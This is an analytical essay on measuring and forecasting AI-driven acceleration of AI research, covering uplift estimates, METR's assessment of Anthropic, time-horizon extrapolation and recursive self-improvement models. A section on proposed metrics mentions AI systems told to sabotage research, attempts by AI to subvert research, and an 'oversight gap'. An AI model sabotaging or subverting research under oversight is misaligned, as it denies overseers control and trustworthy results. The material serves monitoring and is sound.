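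Kwa estimated how the eightfold rise would affect researchers' output. The calculation assumes a researcher who spent half the week coding before AI and gets no help from AI with the other half. In the simplest economic model, known as Cobb-Douglas, research output is the amount of code raised to the power β, multiplied by the amount of other work raised to the power 1 − β, where β is the share of time spent on coding. If β is one half and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

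The obvious doubt concerns how far code can replace other work. Left and right shoes are useful only in pairs, while butter can stand in for margarine, and nobody knows which case is closer to AI research. Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, which is 0 for the shoes and large for the butter. Kwa found that it made surprisingly little difference:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's uplift |
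|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will have moved time away from coding, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if AI sped up each hour of coding enormously. That speed-up frees many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers will have moved time towards coding, and a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough. The two effects nearly cancel for an eightfold increase, but would not for every size of increase.

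At an elasticity of 0, the model becomes Amdahl's law, and code output could at most have doubled. The eightfold rise is therefore evidence against a strict bottleneck, but only if a line of code is still as valuable as before. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers who did some tasks with AI and some without added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's figure by a middle value of 1.83, and allowing for AI helping less with the most important code, lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1.

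Staff may also be writing code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of everything a project depends on. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the repairs that pass a benchmark's tests. This doesn't justify halving Anthropic's figure, because code there has to be accepted before it counts as merged. But if reviewers now have eight times as much to read and have become less strict, the amount of merged code could rise faster than the amount of useful work.

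Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though some colleagues at METR disagree. Under Greenblatt's rule, the simple model's figure of 2.8 means that the laboratory's research goes about 1.8 times as fast. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that AI's acceleration of its overall progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

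All these methods start with individuals and work up to the laboratory. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, instead started with how fast the company's models were improving. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held around fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly to analyse the data.

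The public part of METR's case centres on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR included models that Anthropic had never released, placing them on the timeline by the date when most employees could use them. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, so the company had made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. The estimate depends on several choices:

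| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

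The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. As Brinsa points out, it leaves out the choice of models and the assumed distribution of task difficulty, which alone can move the estimate anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9. METR judged that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so a forecaster should use the wider range.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The first explanation would matter a great deal, because the result is a ratio of the new rate to the old one. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, put the recent trend on METR's chart at 29 points a year, which implies an older rate of about 15. If the older rate had really been 20, the ratio would be below 1.5 with the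 same recent trend.

The gain could also have come partly from a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone would fit a jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. The unreleased models continue along the steeper line, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. dprkay, who redrew the chart, found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the data well. Progress speeds up under both the steeper line and dprkay's fit, but dprkay's fit leaves a smaller speedup to project into future years.

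METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed, not 80% of all progress. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the extra is 0.9 and AI's part of it is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project also read the result as 1.7 and moved their forecasts earlier because of it (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

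The guess about how much AI contributed to the speed-up has weaker support than the measurement of the speed-up itself. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's contribution. The models could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". The benchmarks, which Anthropic's models are increasingly saturating, consist mainly of well-specified tasks. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers it unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work.

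Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its conclusions and describe in general terms what Anthropic had removed. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question.

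A comparison with Anthropic's public statements suggests that the access was worth having. According to Brinsa, the company said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. A private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's view that the public version understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

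### What a doubled pace requires of researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's result to the uplift of the researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. The argument uses effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, and has three steps:

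1. Anthropic's models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If the two had contributed equally to past growth and only the algorithms sped up, algorithmic progress would have to triple to double the total, since half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 times reasonable, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.
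2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the uplift needed to maintain it may be nearer 10 times.

The result is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported in the October polls but far above Kwa's figure from the summer. Under the assumptions in the first two steps, an uplift of 2.8 would make algorithmic progress about 1.7 times as fast. The models' overall progress would be only about a third faster, whereas METR's guess implies that it would be 1.7 times as fast.

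Part of the difference may be real, because Kwa used code from the second quarter and left out help with work other than coding, and Anthropic's staff have had stronger models since then. If the rest isn't real, either METR's figure is too high or the formulas linking labour to progress are wrong. Nobody can tell from public data which explanation is right, so a forecaster who takes 10 as today's uplift is relying on the formulas as much as on METR's measurements.

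### Fourteen proposed metrics

Much of the disagreement comes from a lack of routine measurements. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics that AI companies, governments and outside organisations could begin to track:

| Kind of metric | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI performance on research tasks; the same tasks done by people, AI and mixed teams; how often oversight systems catch an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in compute needed for a given performance |
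| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Operations | How researchers divide their time; defects in AI-generated work; attempts by AI systems to subvert research |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how the company uses its compute; compute as a share of research spending; what AI systems may do without human approval |

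Chan and colleagues' list goes beyond automation because they also want to know whether people can still supervise the research. They define an oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. The gap would widen if AI systems took part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in the systems' work.

Some of the automation metrics would settle questions left open above. Software could record how much time researchers spend on activities such as writing code, designing experiments and checking AI output. If Anthropic's staff now spend 17% of their time coding, the first row of Kwa's table is about right, and if they spend 83%, the third row is. A shift from doing research to directing and reviewing AI systems would also be direct evidence of automation, though a change in the company's priorities could cause a similar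 shift.

Research headcount is easy to collect but can be misleading as a measure of automation. A company might employ fewer researchers if AI could replace them. Until then, AI assistance makes each researcher more valuable, which gives the company a reason to hire more. A growing research staff is therefore compatible with either little automation or a great deal.

The share of research spending that goes to compute has a similar weakness. A company that spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on staff has a share of 60%. If the price of computing power doubled and nothing else changed, the share would rise to 75% without any new automation. Figures on how the company uses its compute would help, since automation should shift more of that compute towards running models internally.

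The yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance comes closest to measuring the pace of research itself. The NanoGPT speedrun applies the same idea on a small scale, as a contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on standard hardware. The entries are public, so anyone can examine how each record was set, which METR's readers cannot do for Anthropic. But an improvement may help a large model more or less than it helps a small one. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of two network designs in which the better one was 6.3 times as efficient at one scale and 26 times as efficient at a scale thirty times larger. A run of new records would show that the search for improvements was going well, but not that AI had caused it or that frontier models had gained as much.

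Companies could track how much of their research AI has taken over by measuring headcount, compute use and the compute share of spending. Chan and colleagues consider these measures relatively straightforward to collect, though someone still has to build systems that classify compute use. Governments could collect the sensitive measures in confidence and publish industry totals. This might have eased the problem with METR's assessment, since a total across several companies reveals less about each one.

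### Revenue, usage and delegation

To measure Drexler's second trend, the spread of AI services, forecasters can start with revenue. Like the time horizon, revenue has no upper limit and is measured in a unit that has meaning outside a test. Customers also tend to stop paying for tools that don't help them, so revenue is harder to inflate than users' own estimates of their productivity.

Revenue shows how much people will pay for AI services but not how much work they hand over. A firm pays the same for AI-drafted customer replies whether its staff rewrite each one or send them all unread. Revenue also depends on prices, so if use tripled while prices halved, revenue would grow by only 50%. A single company's revenue can rise because it wins customers from a rival, so a forecast of the services trend should start from the industry's total. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI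 acceleration?*, judged that frontier revenue seemed to be accelerating because of Anthropic, whose growth might slow to that of the whole field now that it had caught up with OpenAI.

The total would still omit the service that matters most for the first trend, which is AI companies' use of their own models for research. When Anthropic's staff use an unreleased model this way, no customer pays for it, so such use could expand for months with no effect on sales.

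Some measures of AI use among developers are already close to 100%. Dubach cites a survey of 121,000 developers at more than 450 companies, in which 92.6% used AI coding tools at least once a month, and two others that found 93% and 90%. Daily use is lower, at 47% of developers in a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. These figures show that AI tools are widespread in programming, but they are weak evidence of automation, because the monthly figure counts a developer who asks one question a month the same as one who hands over most of the job. Wide use also need not mean faster work, as METR's first trial showed.

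Google has reported that AI generates 50% of its new code. This figure comes closer to measuring work done, but it doesn't measure effort. If the AI-written half is mostly routine code, engineers may still be doing most of the work, and they also have to instruct the AI and check its output.

The most useful measure of automation would be the share of tasks that people delegate entirely to an AI system and don't redo. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures close to this for their own research. Anthropic's chart shows the percentage of its research tasks at different levels of automation over time. OpenAI's figure of 46% for research tasks of two to four hours is a success rate, so it covers only the tasks that someone gives its agents. If staff gave the agents half of all such tasks, the agents would complete 23% of the total.

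Drexler's trend also concerns the range of services, but most of these figures come from programming. To measure range, a forecaster would need a list of tasks from many occupations, along with a record of how often AI systems do each task and whether anyone checks the results. In translation, for example, the forecaster could track the share of documents that clients receive without revision by a human translator. The list would need regular additions to cover new services.

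## Extending a measured trend into the future

To extend a measured trend, a forecaster has to choose a curve, the years of data to fit it to, and the value that will count as reaching a milestone. Forecasters who accept the same measurements can predict dates years apart because they make these choices differently.

For example, suppose the best AI systems have a time horizon of 16 hours and the milestone is about 2,000 hours, a working year. Reaching it would take seven doublings, since 16 × 2⁷ is 2,048. That would take about 25 months at the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, or 49 months at the older rate of one every seven months.

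### Three curves

Both answers assume exponential growth with a constant doubling time T, so the horizon after t months is h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/T), where h₀ is today's horizon.

In faster-than-exponential growth, the doublings get shorter. Suppose the first takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so the second takes 3.24 months and the third 2.92. Adding up the series, n doublings take

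3.6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 36 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

Seven doublings now take about 19 months instead of 25. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total gets ever closer to 36 months without passing it. Solving for the horizon gives

h(t) = h₀ × (1 − t/36)^(−6.6)

At 36 months the bracket is zero and the horizon is infinite.

An infinite horizon can be meaningful. A spreadsheet adds ten million numbers as reliably as ten, so its success rate never falls to 50%, however long the sum is. METR's method would likewise give an AI system an infinite horizon if its success rate on software tasks stopped falling as the tasks got longer. The system could still fail for other reasons, and it would not be infinitely fast or knowledgeable.

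The date is harder to take literally, because one month before it the formula has horizons doubling every three days, too little time to train and test a new model. A forecaster can use such a curve for the next several doublings, but by the 36-month mark either the assumption that doublings keep getting shorter must have failed or the horizon must have stopped being a useful measure.

S-shaped growth starts out like an exponential and then levels off:

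h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−s(t − m)))

L is the ceiling, s sets the steepness and m is the midpoint, when the horizon is half the ceiling and its growth in hours per month starts to slow. Well before the midpoint, the doubling time is close to 0.69/s. With an early doubling time of 3.6 months, a curve with a ceiling of 4,000 hours reaches 2,000 hours after 29 months, while one with a ceiling of 1,000 hours never reaches that level.

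Early data can hardly distinguish these cases. After a year, the curve with the 1,000-hour ceiling has reached 141 hours and the exponential 161, a difference much smaller than the margin of error in METR's estimates for leading models. METR gives a similar reason for not using an S-curve. When the data cover only the left side of the curve, small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. For models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which grows faster than an exponential.

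### Which years to fit

A forecaster who settles on an exponential still has to decide how far back to look. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave three doubling times for METR's series. Each implies a different wait in the worked example. Each also implies a forecast for METR's update of 20 November 2026, starting from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025:

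| Period | Doubling time | Seven doublings take | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 135 days | 31 months | 25 hours |
| 2024 | 185 days | 43 months | 13 hours |
| Long-run average | 210 days | 48 months | 11 hours |

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, or roughly 40 hours. Even the fastest of the three rates was therefore too slow. The human times in METR's new suite are mostly estimates, but they would have to be almost four times the true times for the result to drop to 11 hours.

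The newest data gave the best forecast here, but they will not always. A short period contains few models, so one unusually strong release near the end can make the trend look steeper. The choice of period still matters more than errors in the human timings. The longest doubling time in the table is more than 50% longer than the shortest, while timing errors changed the doubling time by less than 10% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis.

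### A predicted levelling-off

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for the 15 leading models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. The best fit put the turning point at 6 June 2025, already in the past, whereas METR's own S-curve had put it far in the future.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how each side counts errors. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the horizons themselves, which gives the newest models nearly all the weight. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, by Nguyen and Fithian's account. A curve that gave it 10 minutes would be wrong by a factor of 2.5, but by only six minutes. When squared, that error counts one twenty-fifth as much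 as the 30-minute error of giving 2.5 hours to a model with a two-hour horizon. Ge and colleagues' curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's, but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the two fits count errors differently.

Later measurements refute the single S-curve. The horizon should be half the ceiling at the turning point, in June 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons for the leading models on either side of that date as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, so the ceiling should be between three and four hours. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was already 4 hours 50 minutes when episode *47* of the podcast AXRP (2026) discussed it in January, a month before Ge and colleagues' paper came out. For Claude Opus 4.6, even the lower bound of METR's confidence interval was 5.3 hours.

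Ge and colleagues also proposed a two-part model, which is harder to test. It multiplies an S-curve for a model's base capabilities by a term containing another S-curve for reasoning, which companies began to train into models with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. In their model, the base curve turned in November 2024 and the reasoning curve turns on 6 June 2026. They prove that a product of S-curves with staggered turning points can keep growing rapidly until the last one turns. If their model is right, METR's straight line is made up of successive S-curves, and extending it assumes that another advance as large as reasoning will arrive in time.

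The two-part projection stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens. The reasoning part could at most double after its turning point. Faisal reports that in November horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months, with no sign of flattening. Five months is a short test, though, and the model would fit the new data if it had a later turning point or included a third advance. Ge and colleagues offered the model as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast. Progress could still follow stacked S-curves, but forecasters can't use that idea alone to predict when it will level off.

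### The dispute over AI 2027's curve

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) based *AI 2027* partly on extrapolated trends. They later stressed that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, who worked on the scenario's timelines model, had given a 45% chance that the time horizon would grow faster than exponentially, before allowing for automated research.

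There is a reasonable case for a curve that bends upwards. Someone who can manage a month-long software project already has most of the skills for a year-long one, so later doublings may require less new ability than earlier ones. Also, if AI systems eventually match people on tasks of every length, their horizon must become infinite at some date, which never happens under steady doubling. The curve would then have to bend upwards at some point, but we can't infer from this whether the bend has begun or how sharp it will be.

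In June 2025 a critic writing as titotal attacked the model at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Much of the critique concerned what a response, *The practical value of flawed models*, calls the "unjustified weirdness" of the faster-than-exponential curve.

If today's horizon in the worked example were 16 seconds instead of 16 hours, steady doublings of 3.6 months would delay the milestone by about 43 months. Doublings that shorten by 10% each time would delay it by only 12 months, from month 19 to month 31, and the horizon would still become infinite at month 36. The forecast with shortening doublings therefore depends mostly on the 10% figure, which nobody has measured, and very little on METR's measurements of what AI systems can do today.

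Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it came out. According to titotal, Lifland agreed with some of it and promised several changes to the write-up, but disagreed about method. titotal thought most of the objections still applied to the revised model that had appeared on 8 June. In his reply, Lifland argued that even a flawed model was worth publishing, because readers could see where the dates came from and others could criticise it or build on it. *The practical value of flawed models* supports him on this point, although its author had set the probability of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero when running the model.

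Measurements since then have not supported the scenario's faster-than-exponential line. A reader in tdo's discussion noted that the line showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5's in August was 25 minutes. Closing that gap would have taken more than three doublings in under five months.

The fall in the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 could reflect faster-than-exponential growth or a single bend between two straight lines. Only in the first case would doublings keep getting shorter. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, starting from 3.6 months in early 2026, a doubling would have taken about 2.6 months by November, but METR's trend was still at about 3.6. This is only mild evidence for the single bend, because the trend averages over many months and would be slow to show a gradual shortening.

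### Choosing the milestone

Forecasters usually care about an event, such as the automation of programming, and have to decide which value of the trend corresponds to it. The AI Futures Model, built by the group that wrote *AI 2027*, uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, or AC. A leading AI company has an AC when it would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version of the model worked in three steps:

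1. Guess the time horizon that an AC would need.
2. Estimate how much effective compute a system with that horizon would take, from the past relationship between the two.
3. Simulate the growth of effective compute, including any help from AI in research, until it reaches that amount.

Nobody can check the guess in the first step until an AC exists. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time that the same update adopted. In the worked example, moving the milestone has these effects:

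| Horizon required | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | 3.6 months, then 10% shorter each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 24 months | 12 months | 11 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 49 months | 25 months | 19 months |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 60 months | 31 months | 21 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 72 months | 37 months | 24 months |

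The threshold matters a great deal if growth is slow and steady, but much less if each doubling takes less time than the last. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% also adds 2.3 doublings, or eight months at the recent rate, for the imaginary system whose 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon.

By August 2026, the forecasters were dissatisfied with this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagreed strongly about whether horizons would grow faster than exponentially as effective compute increased, and their answers led to "vastly different predictions". The forecasters therefore added two more anchors.

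### Uplift and revenue as anchors

One of the new anchors is coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at the leading companies work with AI. An uplift of 1 means no gain, so the useful quantity is the extra speed, or uplift minus one. A simple version of the method assumes that this extra speed doubles at regular intervals until it reaches the level of an automated coder (AC).

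Kokotajlo's central estimates in August were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an AC, and a doubling time of five months for the extra speed (the uplift minus 1). The extra speed must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the AC arrives in May 2028.

The doubling time came partly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The extra speed therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But the last survey came after Mythos Preview arrived, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend. Correcting for this lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised it to five, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

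With this anchor, the choice of threshold matters less. The full AI Futures Model puts an AC's uplift at 32 in its median case, and using that figure instead of 20 adds less than four months. The main uncertainty is now today's uplift, which better measurement could narrow. The wait is 33 months if today's uplift is 1.2, near the top of the estimates from METR's second trial, and 13 months if it is 4, the figure from Anthropic's survey.

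Steady doubling of the extra speed is also only an approximation. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 90% of the coding instantly, engineers would be ten times as fast, and at 95%, twenty times as fast. Each halving of the remaining human work doubles their speed, so speed can rise sharply as the last tasks are automated. The full model allows for this by using an S-curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The curve's ceiling is above 100%, so the share reaches 100% instead of only approaching it.

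Revenue is the other new anchor. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an AC. They expect revenue growth to slow soon and use a median rate of fivefold to sevenfold a year.

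Revenue projections can depend heavily on the period chosen. Anthropic's revenue tripled in one quarter of 2026, a rate that would multiply it by about 80 in a year. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* calculates that a full year of such growth would bring annualised revenue to $800 billion, roughly the highest of any company in the world, and rejects the projection for that reason.

Readers of the AI Futures Project's update also objected that competition between equally good models could hold revenue down while capabilities rose, and that trial projects and supplier-financed spending could raise revenue without any gain in capability. Lifland and colleagues gave uplift the most weight, though they considered the time horizon easier to measure. They considered revenue a less direct sign of coding ability.

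All three anchors gave similar dates for the AC, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for slightly more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the numbers for each anchor. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged that their existing views might have influenced them. All three anchors also feed into the same model of how effective compute grows, so a mistake in that model would affect every date.

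Different choices by the three forecasters still produced a wide spread. These were their overall forecasts in August, including adjustments for things the model leaves out:

| Forecaster | 10% chance of an AC by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

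Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic implied that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that the probability of this happening by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one.

### When the inputs stop growing

Horizons have lengthened while companies bought more chips, used more power and hired more researchers every year, so the trend includes the effect of that growth. If that growth slows and nothing else speeds up, each doubling will take longer than the last. In the worked example, if each doubling took 10% more time than the last instead of 10% less, seven doublings would take 34 months.

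Spending is the clearest limit on how long the trend can continue. A 2025 estimate put the cost of a five-gigawatt data-centre campus at about $200 billion, with $140 billion for computing equipment and $60 billion for buildings, cooling and power. A company that spent this much in 2028 and tripled its spending every year would spend $1.8 trillion in 2030. Cheaper chips would reduce the bill, but few companies could sustain that growth for long.

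Forecasters therefore often expect growth in computing power to slow around 2030, and Epoch AI has identified bottlenecks that could slow it around then. The 2025 estimate was that data centres already under construction would sustain growth through 2026, with effects on new models through 2027, but it was less certain for later years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, also expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow, not counting any help from automated research. Brendan Halstead, the third author of the August update, had become more optimistic about investment than the model's December 2025 inputs implied.

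The expected slowdown in inputs matters more for the slower projection. Suppose the projection starts at 16 hours in May 2026, when METR's old task suite reached its limit. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach 2,000 hours in mid-2028, before the slowdown. If it doubles every seven months, it would reach that level in mid-2030, so a forecaster who prefers the slower rate should also allow for the inputs slowing.

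Some inputs can reach their limits sooner. One explanation for the faster doublings in time horizons since 2024 is that companies rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, which had used only a small part of their computing power. If reinforcement learning accounts for 1% of training compute, a company can increase it tenfold while raising the total by only 9%. Once it accounts for half, another tenfold increase would require five and a half times as much total compute. Some forecasters who held this view expected horizons to return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. METR's November results do not show that slowdown yet.

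Companies or governments could also choose to limit the inputs. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone using these forecasts to predict when an AC will arrive has to add their own estimate of how likely a deliberate slowdown is and how long it would last.

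## How automated research can speed up its own trend

AI research gets chips, electricity and salaries from outside, but it also produces one of its own inputs, because better AI systems can do part of the work of building the next ones. Most anchor trends have no such feedback loop. Solar panels, for example, have been getting cheaper for decades, but cheaper panels don't help design the next ones. A line fitted to past AI progress already includes the help that AI gave researchers in those years. If AI now gives them much more help, extending the line will understate future progress.

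People often call this loop recursive self-improvement, but they use the term differently. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a METR note on a longer paper with the same title, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) point out that some writers mean any feedback, while others mean only feedback that makes growth faster than exponential. They prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster even if the supply of people, chips and other outside inputs stops growing. Some feedback isn't always enough for this, just as a microphone near a loudspeaker always picks up some of its own sound but howls only if the sound comes back louder each time.

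### The growth model

The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to describe innovation in general. Applied to AI, it tracks the quality of the software, A, measured by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. If A doubles, half the computing power is enough. The growth rate of A depends on research effort, R, and on A itself:

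growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, so with a λ of 0.5, four times the effort doubles the growth rate. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a β of 0.4 and constant effort, the growth rate falls by 24% each time A doubles.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

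growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises over time if λ is larger than β and falls if it is smaller. The returns to research, r, are the ratio λ/β, so the dividing line is an r of 1. In these examples the first doubling takes six months:

| λ | β | r | Growth rate after each doubling of A | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 7% faster | 45 months |
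| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | unchanged | 60 months |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 13% slower | 121 months |

An r below 1 still allows a burst of rapid progress when AI takes over the research. Suppose this multiplies research effort by ten overnight. With a λ of 0.5, the growth rate jumps to 3.2 times its old value. If β is 0.7, the growth rate then falls by 13% with each doubling and returns to its old value after about eight doublings. By then the software has improved about 300-fold, in 30 months rather than the 50 needed at the old pace. A forecaster therefore needs to know the size of the initial jump as well as r.

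### Estimates of r

Past growth gives an estimate of r, provided that the growth was steady. If A grew at a constant rate while research effort increased, the benefit of the extra effort must have just cancelled the growing difficulty of finding ideas. It follows that

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of research effort

where both are continuous rates, so a quantity that triples every year grows at ln 3. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the paper behind the METR note, took A to have tripled every year. They assumed that research effort had also tripled, since staff numbers and computing power for experiments had each grown by about that much. That makes r equal to ln 3 / ln 3, or 1, exactly on the dividing line.

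Both growth rates are uncertain, so r could be much lower or higher. The collected estimates of software progress include 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of frontier models and 10-fold a year for the whole development process. If effort still triples each year, the first estimate gives an r of 0.8 and the second gives 2.1. If A tripled while effort only doubled, r would be 1.6.

Earlier work left the same doubt. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r separately for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimates ranged from below 1 to above it, with much of the probability above 1, but Ho and Whitfill considered the underlying measures of research input and output very imperfect. In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded that feedback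 could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same report for the finding that software progress would not accelerate with a fixed number of human researchers. The two findings are compatible because, with a fixed number of human researchers, R stays constant as A grows and only β has an effect, whereas with AI researchers R grows too.

Until AI does all the research, effort need not grow in proportion to A, so an r of 1 does not measure how strong the loop is now. Cunningham and colleagues therefore asked how much research effort would have to rise with each point on Epoch's index for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimated that doubling A adds about 4.5 points. With an r of 1, effort would have to double over those 4.5 points, or rise by roughly 15% per point.

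They then compared this threshold of 15% per point with experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI sped engineers up at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold.

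Both numbers are uncertain. Staff gave the fourfold estimate for Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for a different model. The fourfold estimate is probably too high, and it describes people's output, which is only one part of research effort. Under Greenblatt's rule, which raises researchers' speed to the power of 0.55, the 9% would shrink to about 5%. But an r of 2.1 would lower the threshold to 7%, which the 9% would exceed. The conclusion that the loop is still too weak therefore depends on which estimate of past software progress is used.

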